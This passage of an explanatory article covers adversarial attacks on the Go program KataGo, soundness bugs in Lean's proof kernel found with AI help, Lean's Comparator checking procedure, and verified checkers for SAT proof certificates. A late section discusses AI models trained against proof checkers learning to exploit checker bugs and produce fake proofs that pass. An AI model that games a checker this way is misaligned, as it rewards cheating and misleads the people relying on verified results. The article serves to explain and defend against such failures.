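The attacker loses to amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, one of the best human players, reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 in a 2026 match in which he started with a two-stone advantage.

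KataGo's creator, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, but after more training it found a variation that worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that new ring attacks beat later versions of Wu's defense and two other defenses. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, because the usual kind of neural network processes the board locally and might have trouble recognizing a large ring.

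| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
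| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

*Beyond the Board* reports that an attacker won 27% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The May 2024 network had more training against rings, but it lost 56% of its games to a different attacker at the same number of visits. Because the attackers differed, these figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker that won 42% at 4,096 visits took about a quarter as much computing power to train as the defended program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, but defending against an attacker who can adapt takes many. They also found an attack that doesn't use rings, in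 which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

Wu says in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover by adding examples. In August 2026 KataGo's public training run began switching to transformer networks, which are stronger than the old ones. Neither greater strength nor a transformer was enough to stop the earlier attacks, so testing whether the new networks are safer requires training new attackers against them.

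### What a single rating hides

These results are non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No single scale of strength can represent all three results. For example, if each pair played 100 games, the attacker might beat KataGo 97–3, KataGo might beat an amateur 99–1, and the amateur might beat the attacker 90–10. The first score is close to the real one, and the other two are invented.

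Out of 200 games each, the attacker scores 107, KataGo 102 and the amateur 91. The Elo ratings that best fit these scores put the attacker 16 points above their average, KataGo 5 above and the amateur 21 below. These ratings predict that KataGo will score 54% against the amateur and 48% against the attacker. Its actual scores are 99% and 3%.

Real rating lists look more sensible because they rarely include programs built to exploit one opponent. Even if they did, the effect would be easy to miss. If KataGo scored 60% in matches against 100 ordinary opponents and 3% in an equally long match against one attacker, its overall score would be 59.4%. The match against the attacker would lower its rating by about 4 Elo, which is less than the 8-point error margin on Pohl's chess list.

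KataGo's own ratings come from games among many versions of the program, to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. This helps if the versions have different weaknesses, but not if they all have the same one. According to KataGo's site, the ratings may also be slightly inflated because the networks only play each other.

Cycles like this may well matter less when strong programs play each other. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. But a weak program that has learned one way to win could still beat a strong one, and training by self-play gives a program little practice against opponents unlike itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the same attack might not work as well in chess.

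A program's rating is good evidence of how it will do against opponents like those it has already played, but it doesn't rule out frequent losses to someone who can study the program and look for a weakness. A successful attack shows that such a weakness exists, while a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none. KataGo's defenses twice stopped an existing attacker completely and then lost to a newly trained one.

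## Checking a formal proof with a small trusted program

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas tests of a chess or Go engine cover only some of the possible positions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if each step follows one of a fixed set of rules. But the kernel can have bugs, and in 2026 people working with AI models found several that let Lean's kernel accept false statements.

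### Searching for a proof and checking it

Users of a proof assistant rarely write out every step. They call tactics, programs that carry out part of the argument, such as simplifying an equation or splitting a problem into cases. A tactic can use trial and error, search or suggestions from an AI model, but it can't certify the result. In Lean it has to produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in the formal language, which the kernel checks. If a tactic has a bug, the kernel normally rejects the term it produces, so the user loses some time but doesn't end up with a false theorem.

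Take the claim that if P implies Q, and Q implies R, then P implies R. In Lean, the statement and a proof look like this:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) : P → R := by
  intro h
  apply g
  apply f
  exact h
```

The first line is the statement. It gives the name *f* to the assumption that P implies Q, and the name *g* to the assumption that Q implies R. The other lines are tactics. The line "intro h" assumes P and names that assumption *h*, which leaves R to prove. Since Q implies R by *g*, it is now enough to prove Q. Since P implies Q by *f*, it is enough to prove P, which is assumption *h*.

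The tactics themselves never reach the kernel. It receives the term they built, which apart from some labels is

```
fun h => g (f h)
```

Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel checks the term from the inside out. The function *f* turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, and *h* is a proof of P, so *f h* is a proof of Q. The function *g* turns a proof of Q into a proof of R, so *g (f h)* is a proof of R. The whole term therefore turns a proof of P into a proof of R, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If a faulty tactic had skipped a step and produced *g h*, the kernel would have rejected the term, because *g* needs a proof of Q and *h* is a proof of P.

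In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro describes Lean's logic with only six kinds of expression, and this proof needs just a few of them. The real kernel handles twelve, partly for speed. For example, it multiplies large whole numbers with ordinary computer arithmetic, because the pure logic would have to count up to them one at a time. It also has to decide when two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal by computation. In the worst case that would take far too long, so the kernel relies on shortcuts. Additions like these can introduce bugs. Carneiro recounts that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history, but some appeared when the developers extended the kernel for Lean 4.

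### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Lean produces a proof object that anyone can check separately. An older design keeps no proof object and instead restricts which code can create a theorem. The computer scientist Robin Milner pioneered this design in a system called LCF. According to Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, its main attraction is that users can write their own code to build proofs without risking correctness.

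In HOL Light, a proof assistant of this kind, "theorem" is a protected data type. A user's program can hold theorems, inspect them and pass them around, but it can make new ones only by calling the kernel's functions. Ten of those functions are the rules of inference:

- Anything equals itself.
- If a = b and b = c, then a = c.
- Equal functions applied to equal arguments give equal results.
- If two formulas are equal for an arbitrary input, the functions they define are equal.
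- Applying a function to its own variable gives back its formula.
- If two statements are equal and one is a theorem, so is the other.
- Any statement follows from itself as an assumption.
- If each of two statements follows from the other, they are equal.
- A theorem about a variable still holds with an expression in the variable's place.
- A theorem about a general type still holds for a specific one.

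HOL Light adds three axioms and some rules for introducing definitions. The second function takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. If it is given a = b and d = c, it returns an error. Even a tactic with thousands of lines of code can create theorems only through these functions.

HOL Light saves memory because it doesn't have to store the proof. But an outsider who doubts a theorem has to rerun the program that produced it and trust the programming language, OCaml, to enforce the protection. With a stored proof term, the outsider can check the proof with their own software, without running the code that produced it. Lean's procedure for checking proofs from strangers depends on this.

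### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. This is usually enough for a proof written in good faith. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends further checks when a proof might be malicious, and it puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

The check marks aren't enough because a Lean file can change Lean's notation and run arbitrary code when someone compiles it. A two-line example in *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) makes + mean multiplication for whole numbers, then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The example passed Lean's build, a check of the axioms it used and a tool that rechecks stored proofs. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 = 0, but anyone reading the theorem would think the kernel had made a mistake.

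Lean's developers built a tool to deal with such cases, with feedback from the organizers of a mathematics competition for AI systems. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

1. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in their own file, with a placeholder for the proof and using only libraries they trust. This stops the submitter from changing the question. They must not have compiled the submission beforehand, because its code could have altered the file.
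2. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, where its code can read files but can write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder. This stops the submission from tampering with Lean or with the checker.
3. A separate program exports the definitions and proofs as plain data. Lean's normal compiled files load straight into the computer's memory, so a malformed one could attack the checker. The exported data contains nothing to run.
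4. Comparator compares the statement in the submission with the one in the trusted file, including every definition that either depends on. Rute's trick fails here, because the two files mean different things by "+".
5. Comparator lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the user hasn't permitted. The usual choice is Lean's three standard ones. This rules out a proof with a gap in it, which Lean records as an extra axiom, and a proof that simply assumes its conclusion.
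6. The kernel checks all the exported definitions and proofs again. This catches anything that got into Lean's records without a check.
7. As an option, a second kernel called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, checks the same data. A false proof now has to get past both kernels.

The fifth step also rules out proofs that rely on compiled code. Lean can settle some statements quickly by running a compiled program and accepting its output, but an outside checker has no access to Lean's compiler, so it can't confirm the result. An extra axiom marks each such proof.

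A submission that passes Comparator proves the statement in the trusted file, as long as Lean's logic is consistent, the sandbox is not breached and at least one of the kernels is correct. The statement may still not express the claim people care about, and this is harder to check when the submitter supplies part of it. In the developers' example, a challenge asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an answer that the submitter fills in. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a submitter could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, so the developers require another check, possibly by a person, for any challenge with blanks.

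### The soundness bugs of 2026

To show that a checker is unsound, testers look for a proof of "False", a proposition that by definition has no proof, that the checker accepts. Every other statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts one such proof can be made to accept anything. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the checker is sound.

In March 2026, testers used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False. They found seven in Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar logic, and none in Lean's official kernel. Four months later, Lean's developers released emergency fixes.

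Some of the year's faults were outside the kernel's logic. In January, Hanson (2026) posted a malformed definition that made Lean appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem from a single standard axiom. The apparent proof passed two older rechecking tools but not Comparator. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error found in April in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The error emerged when a formally verified compression program was tested on many random inputs. The program's proof did not cover the runtime.

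Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then found a bug in the kernel itself, which the developers fixed on July 22. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that the bug could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug didn't affect Comparator, because Comparator keeps the submission's code away from the kernel.

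Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

The proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel did not check part of certain data type definitions. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check that part, but Kumar's proof sent its definition directly to the kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers proposed a fix within an hour. The bug was in the kernel's code, not in the rules of Lean's logic. But the developers acknowledged in *Lean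 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) that it could be exploited even through Comparator. *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, from the security company VulnCheck, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected and rates the severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists three more soundness bugs, one of which affected Comparator users who relied on the official kernel alone. The developers released more kernel and runtime fixes on August 21, and in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) they encouraged everyone on an older version to upgrade.

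Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more ways to prove False. Two came from bugs in the kernel. The third came from a bug in the runtime's memory management and needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. All three required specially constructed input. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), the developers fixed them in September and made the kernel double-check some of its own work.

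The same release fixed a string-handling fault that the security company Trail of Bits had found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text, one defined in the logic and one compiled for speed, and they gave different answers for some extreme inputs. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to produce a tiny "proof" of the theorem, which received blue check marks. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on the assumption that compiled code can be trusted, and this assumption appeared in the list of axioms.

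For each of these faults in the July to September releases, some other check would probably have stopped a false proof:

| Fixed in | Part that failed | What would still have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1 | Kernel, with hostile code in the same process | Comparator |
| Lean 4.32.2 | Kernel, checking data type definitions | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Lean 4.33.0 | Kernel, recognizing which types are propositions | nanoda |
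| Lean 4.34.0 | Kernel, reusing earlier comparisons | nanoda |
| Lean 4.34.0 | Kernel, deciding whether a term is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, a third kernel |
| Lean 4.34.0 | Runtime, memory management | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |
| Lean 4.34.0 | Compiled string function | The list of axioms |

No single check appears in every row. Nanoda would have stopped several of the kernel bugs, but it also accepted the false proof in the fifth row. Lean4lean probably didn't have the bug that let that proof through, but it had the one behind the Collatz proof.

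### Why it matters whether kernels share faults

A second kernel helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each kernel wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both accept one faulty proof in a million. If a tenth of the first kernel's mistakes come from something the second copied, both accept about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

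New kernels are often copied from existing ones. Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, closely follows the official C++ code. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro notes that most bugs and oddities in one also occur in the other. This helps in studying the official kernel, because a bug in the copy points to a bug in the original, but it makes lean4lean less useful as a second opinion. In the case of the Collatz proof, de Moura reports that lean4lean had inherited the official kernel's fault.

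Counting kernels can therefore give a false sense of security. The developers maintain a public site, Lean Kernel Arena, that runs many kernels on the same good and bad proofs. According to its page *Checker "sonanoda"*, one kernel rejected all 49 bad proofs, but it is a modified copy of nanoda, so the two may well share faults that the tests don't cover. The site does make it harder for a known fault to return. For example, its *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* is a proof of False, about 5,300 lines long, that every kernel should reject.

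Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, so it did not share the Collatz bug, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled another kind of expression. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs at once. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date copy rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

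In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, longtime critics of machine-checked proof, instead attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". De Moura's account is more specific, closer to the events and consistent with the release notes. It is also more worrying in one respect, because the one-in-a-million figure assumes that faulty proofs arise by accident. Someone trying to deceive the checkers can look for a bug in each and combine them in one proof. A second independent kernel therefore doubles the attacker's work but doesn't make success astronomically unlikely. Running old versions makes that work much easier, because their bugs are public.

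### Proving that the checker is correct

A more ambitious approach is to use a proof assistant to prove that the kernel follows the rules. Trying to do this can expose bugs that testers miss. While verifying lean4lean, Carneiro got stuck on a lemma about a number that Lean stores in 20 bits. If the number grew too large, Lean printed an error message and used zero instead. It then treated some expressions that contained variables as if they had none. Carneiro found a way to use this to derive a contradiction, and the developers changed the code.

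The verification is incomplete. Carneiro has proved the main type-checking functions correct, assuming some unproved conjectures about Lean's logic. An earlier pen-and-paper proof of those conjectures contained an error. The verification also doesn't yet cover data type definitions, which is where lean4lean had its copy of the Collatz bug.

Simpler logics are easier to verify in full. Kumar co-authored Candle, a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. The Lean bug is real, though Kumar published the false Collatz proof partly to promote a company that uses Candle. Joachim Breitner of the Lean team has taken an intermediate approach with lean-inductive-models, a tool that translates Lean's complicated data type definitions into simpler ones. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from one of the bugs Selsam reported.

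A complete verification of Lean's kernel would show that the program follows the rules of Lean's logic, but not that those rules are consistent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove that its own logic is consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. Confidence in the rules would have to come from elsewhere, such as a proof in a stronger theory.

### What a bug means for theorems already checked

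A soundness bug means that the kernel accepts some bad proofs, but the proof of any particular theorem may still be sound. The Collatz bug mattered only for definitions that bypassed Lean's front end, and mathematicians writing ordinary proofs have no reason to bypass it. Similarly, the developers wrote that Selsam's three reports matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for projects that compile only their own code.

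Because the proofs are stored as data, anyone can rerun them after a kernel bug is fixed. Any proof that depended on the bug will now fail, and for those that pass, that bug is no longer a reason to doubt them. A failed proof does not show that the theorem is false. Kumar's invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, for instance, is no evidence for or against the conjecture.

DeMillo and Lipton think the danger is greater than this. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. They argue that to accept those 162, a mathematician has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath it, all written by people who could have made mistakes. They add that a single false statement in a widely used library would allow a proof of anything, and that the more proofs machines produce, the less likely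 anyone is to notice such an error.

Formal checking doesn't remove the need for trust, though the volume of proofs is a weaker reason for concern. People read each proof less closely as the number grows, but a corrected kernel rechecks every stored proof equally thoroughly, however many there are. Once someone had fixed a kernel bug, any false statement it had let into a library would fail the recheck, along with everything that depended on that statement. A bug that nobody has found yet is a harder problem.

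Both human readers and proof assistants can miss errors in a proof. According to *Formal proof*, a set of lecture slides, Henri Poincaré found a fundamental error in a prize-winning 1890 paper only after the journal had printed the issue and delivered copies to some subscribers. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another could turn up at any time.

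### Whether AI models will learn to fool the checker

AI companies train models to write proofs by rewarding them when a checker accepts the result. If the checker has a bug, a model that happens to exploit it gets the same reward as one that found a real proof, and further training makes the model exploit it more often. Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness only after training an opponent to look for it. Training a model against Lean could expose bugs in Lean in the same way, even if no one intends it to.

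In 2026 a practitioner with about eight years' experience in formal methods, who also works in computer security, bet another practitioner $256 that within a year someone would post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is found to be flawed. The first practitioner wins only if at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing the proof and still take 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The money goes to charity either way.

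The security specialist argues that training of this kind has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and that companies have strong financial reasons to use proof checking in such training. The specialist also thinks that nobody can list in advance every way to attack a computer system. Some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which no proof about the software would cover.

The other bettor writes and reviews Lean code that extends Lean itself. This programmer also expects AI models to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat, but expects the community to notice quickly, because a fake proof has to get past the kernel and also look normal under every other kind of inspection. The Collatz proof did not look normal. If someone writes its faulty definition back out as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. The code needed to bypass the front end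 is also distinctive enough that a text search will often find it. Because Comparator exports the proof as inert data, experts can also load it into a clean copy of Lean and examine it without running anything the submitter wrote.

These are good reasons to think that experts who suspect a proof can find what is wrong with it. The Collatz proof drew suspicion because it claimed to settle a famous problem, and it was short enough to read. The programmer concedes that a small exploit in a very large proof would be much harder to find, and AI models can produce millions of lines. Experts might never examine a false proof of an obscure lemma. Such a proof wouldn't count for the bet, but other proofs could build on it.

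The bet also concerns only published proofs. During training, a program gives the reward as soon as the checker accepts a proof, and nobody spends 48 hours examining it. The experts' inspection methods would help there only if the company automated them. Running several kernels on each proof would make accidental rewards for cheating rarer. Rechecking accepted proofs after each kernel fix would show whether the model had been exploiting the bug, but by then the model would already have learned from those rewards.

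## Checking computer proofs too large for anyone to read

In 2010 the Polymath project, an online collaboration of mathematicians, searched for long, balanced sequences of +1s and −1s. In these sequences, if you add up every *k*-th term from the start, for any step size *k*, the running total never goes below −2 or above 2. Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh (2019), in *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems*, recount that the project found many such sequences of 1,124 terms and, despite a lot of computing, none longer. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers later said this convinced him that 1,124 was the limit. In 2014 Konev and Lisitsa used a SAT solver, a general-purpose search program, to find a sequence of 1,160 terms, and showed that no such sequence of 1,161 terms exists.

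Anyone can confirm the sequence of 1,160 terms by adding. The claim about 1,161 terms is that no such sequence exists, and the mistake about 1,124 shows that a failed search is not enough to establish this, so the solver also has to supply a proof. Some of these proofs take up hundreds of terabytes, so nobody can read them, but a short program can check them.

### From a question to a certificate

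A SAT solver takes a list of clauses about variables that are either true or false. Each clause, such as "a or not b", requires at least one of its alternatives to hold. The solver looks for values of the variables that satisfy every clause at once.

To prove a conjecture that no object of a certain kind exists, someone first writes clauses that such an object would have to satisfy, which amounts to assuming that the conjecture is false. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, they are a witness that the conjecture is false. Otherwise the solver derives new clauses, recording each one in a file, until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never hold. A second program, the checker, reads the file and confirms that every step is legitimate.

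Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates this with a formula of four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

In the certificate format LRAT, with 1 standing for *a* and 2 for *b*, two lines are enough to refute it:

```
5  1  0  1 2  0
6  0  5 3 4  0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which is "a". The numbers between the two zeros are hints that list the earlier clauses to use, in order. The checker assumes the opposite of the new clause, so *a* is false. Clause 1 then forces *b* to be true. Clause 2 requires *a* to be true or *b* to be false, but neither holds. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts clause 5.

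The second line adds the empty clause. Clause 5 makes *a* true, clause 3 then makes *b* true, and clause 4 fails, so no values satisfy all four clauses. If the hints on the first line had been 1 and 3, the checker would have found clause 3 already satisfied, reached no contradiction and rejected the line.

### The Pythagorean triples proof

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can each be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) collected the prize by proving, in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for those from 1 to 7,825, and therefore impossible for all of them.

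Their formula has one variable per number, and the variable is true if the number is red. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the three to be red, and the other requires at least one not to be red. The 9,472 triples up to 7,825 give 18,944 clauses.

A coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 fits in less than a kilobyte, and a program can check it against every triple in a second. Ruling out a coloring of the numbers up to 7,825 means excluding 2^7825 possibilities, or about 10^2355. The solver could exclude huge groups of them together, but its proof was still almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the coloring. Some gap of this kind is probably unavoidable. Most computer scientists believe that formulas without a solution do not, in general, have short proofs that none exists.

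The researchers first simplified the formula. If a number appears in only one triple, it can take whichever color that triple needs, so they removed the triple and repeated this. They also fixed the color of 2,520, the number that appears in the most triples. Swapping red and blue turns any valid coloring into another valid one, so fixing one number's color can't eliminate every solution. But "2,520 is red" does not follow from the other clauses. The proof format, DRAT, therefore also allows steps that may remove some solutions as long as they don't remove all.

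Next they split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixes the colors of between 12 and 49 numbers. Solving them took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. A valid coloring could have existed in any case missing from the list, so the proof includes a separate certificate that the list is complete. This certificate refutes a formula that only a coloring outside all million cases could satisfy.

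Even after compression, the full proof took up 14 terabytes, which was too much to share. The researchers instead published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided each case further. The file doesn't contain the derived clauses, so a skeptic has to run a solver for about 13,000 hours to regenerate them and then spend another 16,000 hours checking them. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the download link no longer worked by August 2026.

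No valid coloring extends to 7,825, and the reason is short. In every valid coloring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one color, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be either color. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the statement about every valid coloring is itself a claim that no exceptions exist, and it rests on computation. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

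### How hints made verified checking practical

The original check used ordinary software that nobody had proved correct. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, wrote a new checker in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. They proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution, and used Rocq to turn it into a runnable program.

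They then repeated the Pythagorean computation. Solving the million cases again took 508 days of processor time, adding hints to the proofs took 871, and the verified check took 2,608, for a total of almost 11 years. Confirming that the cases covered everything took 12 minutes. The hints increased the size of the proofs from 175 to 389 terabytes, but the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory because it read the proof a little at a time and discarded clauses once the file marked them as no longer needed.

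The larger files were worthwhile because the hints remove the hardest part of checking. Without them, a checker has to search the formula for clauses that force a value, and a single line of the proof may need thousands of these clauses. Fast programs for this search use complicated data structures that are hard to verify in a proof assistant. The hints list the clauses, so the checker only has to look them up. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote a complete checker in 25 lines of Python.

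Their optimized C version checked 280 proofs with hints in 14 minutes, while the standard checker, drat-trim, took about 30 hours on the same proofs without hints. The 14 minutes exclude the more than three days that a modified drat-trim needed to add the hints. Users don't have to trust the program that adds hints, any more than they have to trust a Lean tactic, because a wrong hint can only make the verified checker reject a proof.

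The first proof format with hints couldn't express steps like fixing the color of the number 2,520. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, a format that can. A verified checker in Rocq then took 8 minutes and 25 seconds to confirm the simplification of the Pythagorean formula, the only solver step that the earlier check hadn't covered. Another, in the theorem prover ACL2, took under 9 seconds to check the 68,667 clauses added in that step. Some solvers now write LRAT directly, so their proofs don't need a separate conversion.

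A larger proof soon followed, for the problem of coloring the numbers from 1 upwards so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one color. People can solve the two-color case by hand. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Two colors therefore work only up to 4.

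*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2018) showed that the numbers 1 to 160 can be colored with five colors so that no solution of a + b = c is all one color, and that the numbers 1 to 161 cannot. A solver finds a coloring for 160 in less than a minute. Ruling out 161 took 14 years of processor time and produced a proof of 2.18 petabytes, even when compressed. The time for checking the proof is usually given as 36 years of processor time, but that includes 20.5 years spent producing a version of it in the LRAT format. The check itself, by a formally verified program, took 15.6 years, only slightly longer than solving the problem.

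### What a verified checker takes for granted

A checker reads the formula from a file, and a fault in the code that reads it can make the checker check a different formula. Philipp found such a fault in drat-trim. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable "010" to be false, drat-trim read "010" as a base-eight number, which equals 8. It then found a contradiction in a formula that has an obvious solution. Heule guarded against errors like this by making the Schur checker print the formula it had read and comparing the output with the original file.

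A solver can also misread its input and give a correct proof for the wrong problem. Philipp gave a solver called Sundance a script that temporarily assumes x = 1, withdraws the assumption and then assumes x = 2. Sundance kept both assumptions, reported a contradiction and produced a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid for the problem Sundance had solved. A checker therefore needs to read the original problem rather than the solver's version of it.

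Someone must first translate the mathematical question into clauses. If the encoding program leaves out a Pythagorean triple, the proof that no valid coloring exists still holds, because adding the missing restriction cannot create a solution. But an extra clause could invalidate the proof by ruling out a valid coloring. A witness avoids this problem because anyone can check a coloring against the triples without using the formula.

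The original encoder for the Pythagorean problem was 19 lines of C, and the one for the Schur problem was about a dozen. Both are short enough to check by reading. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp proved in Rocq that the formula has a solution exactly when a coloring up to 7,825 exists. They also proved that the simplifications and the division into cases were sound. They wanted to replace the informal steps in the original argument, though they had found no error in it.

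More recent projects verify the encoding from the start. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026), a paper on fair division, shows among other results that three people can always divide seven goods so that nobody would envy another person's share if any one item were removed from it. A Lean proof shows that the formula expresses this problem, and drat-trim checks that the formula has no solution. *LeanCSP* (2026) describes a framework in which users prove a reformulation correct once for a whole family of problems. The framework rejects reformulations without a proof.

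Even a correct checker depends on the hardware it runs on. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers whose correctness proofs extend down to the machine code, so users don't have to trust a compiler. The organizers of the annual SAT competitions use these checkers to audit results. Users still have to trust the definitions of the input format and of "no solution", the theorem prover behind the correctness proof, and a mathematical model of the processor and memory. If a memory chip fails in a way the model doesn't include, the correctness proof no longer applies. A random fault is more likely to make the checker reject a valid proof than to hide the one bad step in an invalid one, and running the check on another machine would usually expose the error.

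For the largest proofs, repeating the check means repeating the whole computation, because nobody keeps the certificate files. Szeider's tool at least removes the need to store them by checking a certificate while the solver is still writing it. It also turns the result into a Lean theorem. Szeider used it on 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem about empty hexagons without saving any of them.

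These theorems require more trust than an ordinary Lean proof. Lean's kernel can replay small certificates step by step, but it runs out of memory on large ones. Szeider instead runs a verified checker as compiled code, so each theorem depends on an extra axiom of a kind Comparator normally rejects.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's project tested whether AI agents could build verified checkers without anyone reading their code. The agents, most of them running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which came to about 5,000 lines. The Isabelle specification for SAT certificates is 26 lines long.

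For most certificate formats, separate agents wrote two checkers. They proved one correct in Isabelle and the other, a faster version in Rust, with a tool called Verus. Verus relies on the solver z3, one of the programs the project was meant to avoid trusting, so the agents extended z3 to produce certificates and checked all 3,726 of its answers for 20 packages of code, including the new checkers. Each certificate also had to pass a checker that was proved correct in Isabelle without z3, which keeps the argument from being circular. On large SAT proofs, the Rust checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one.

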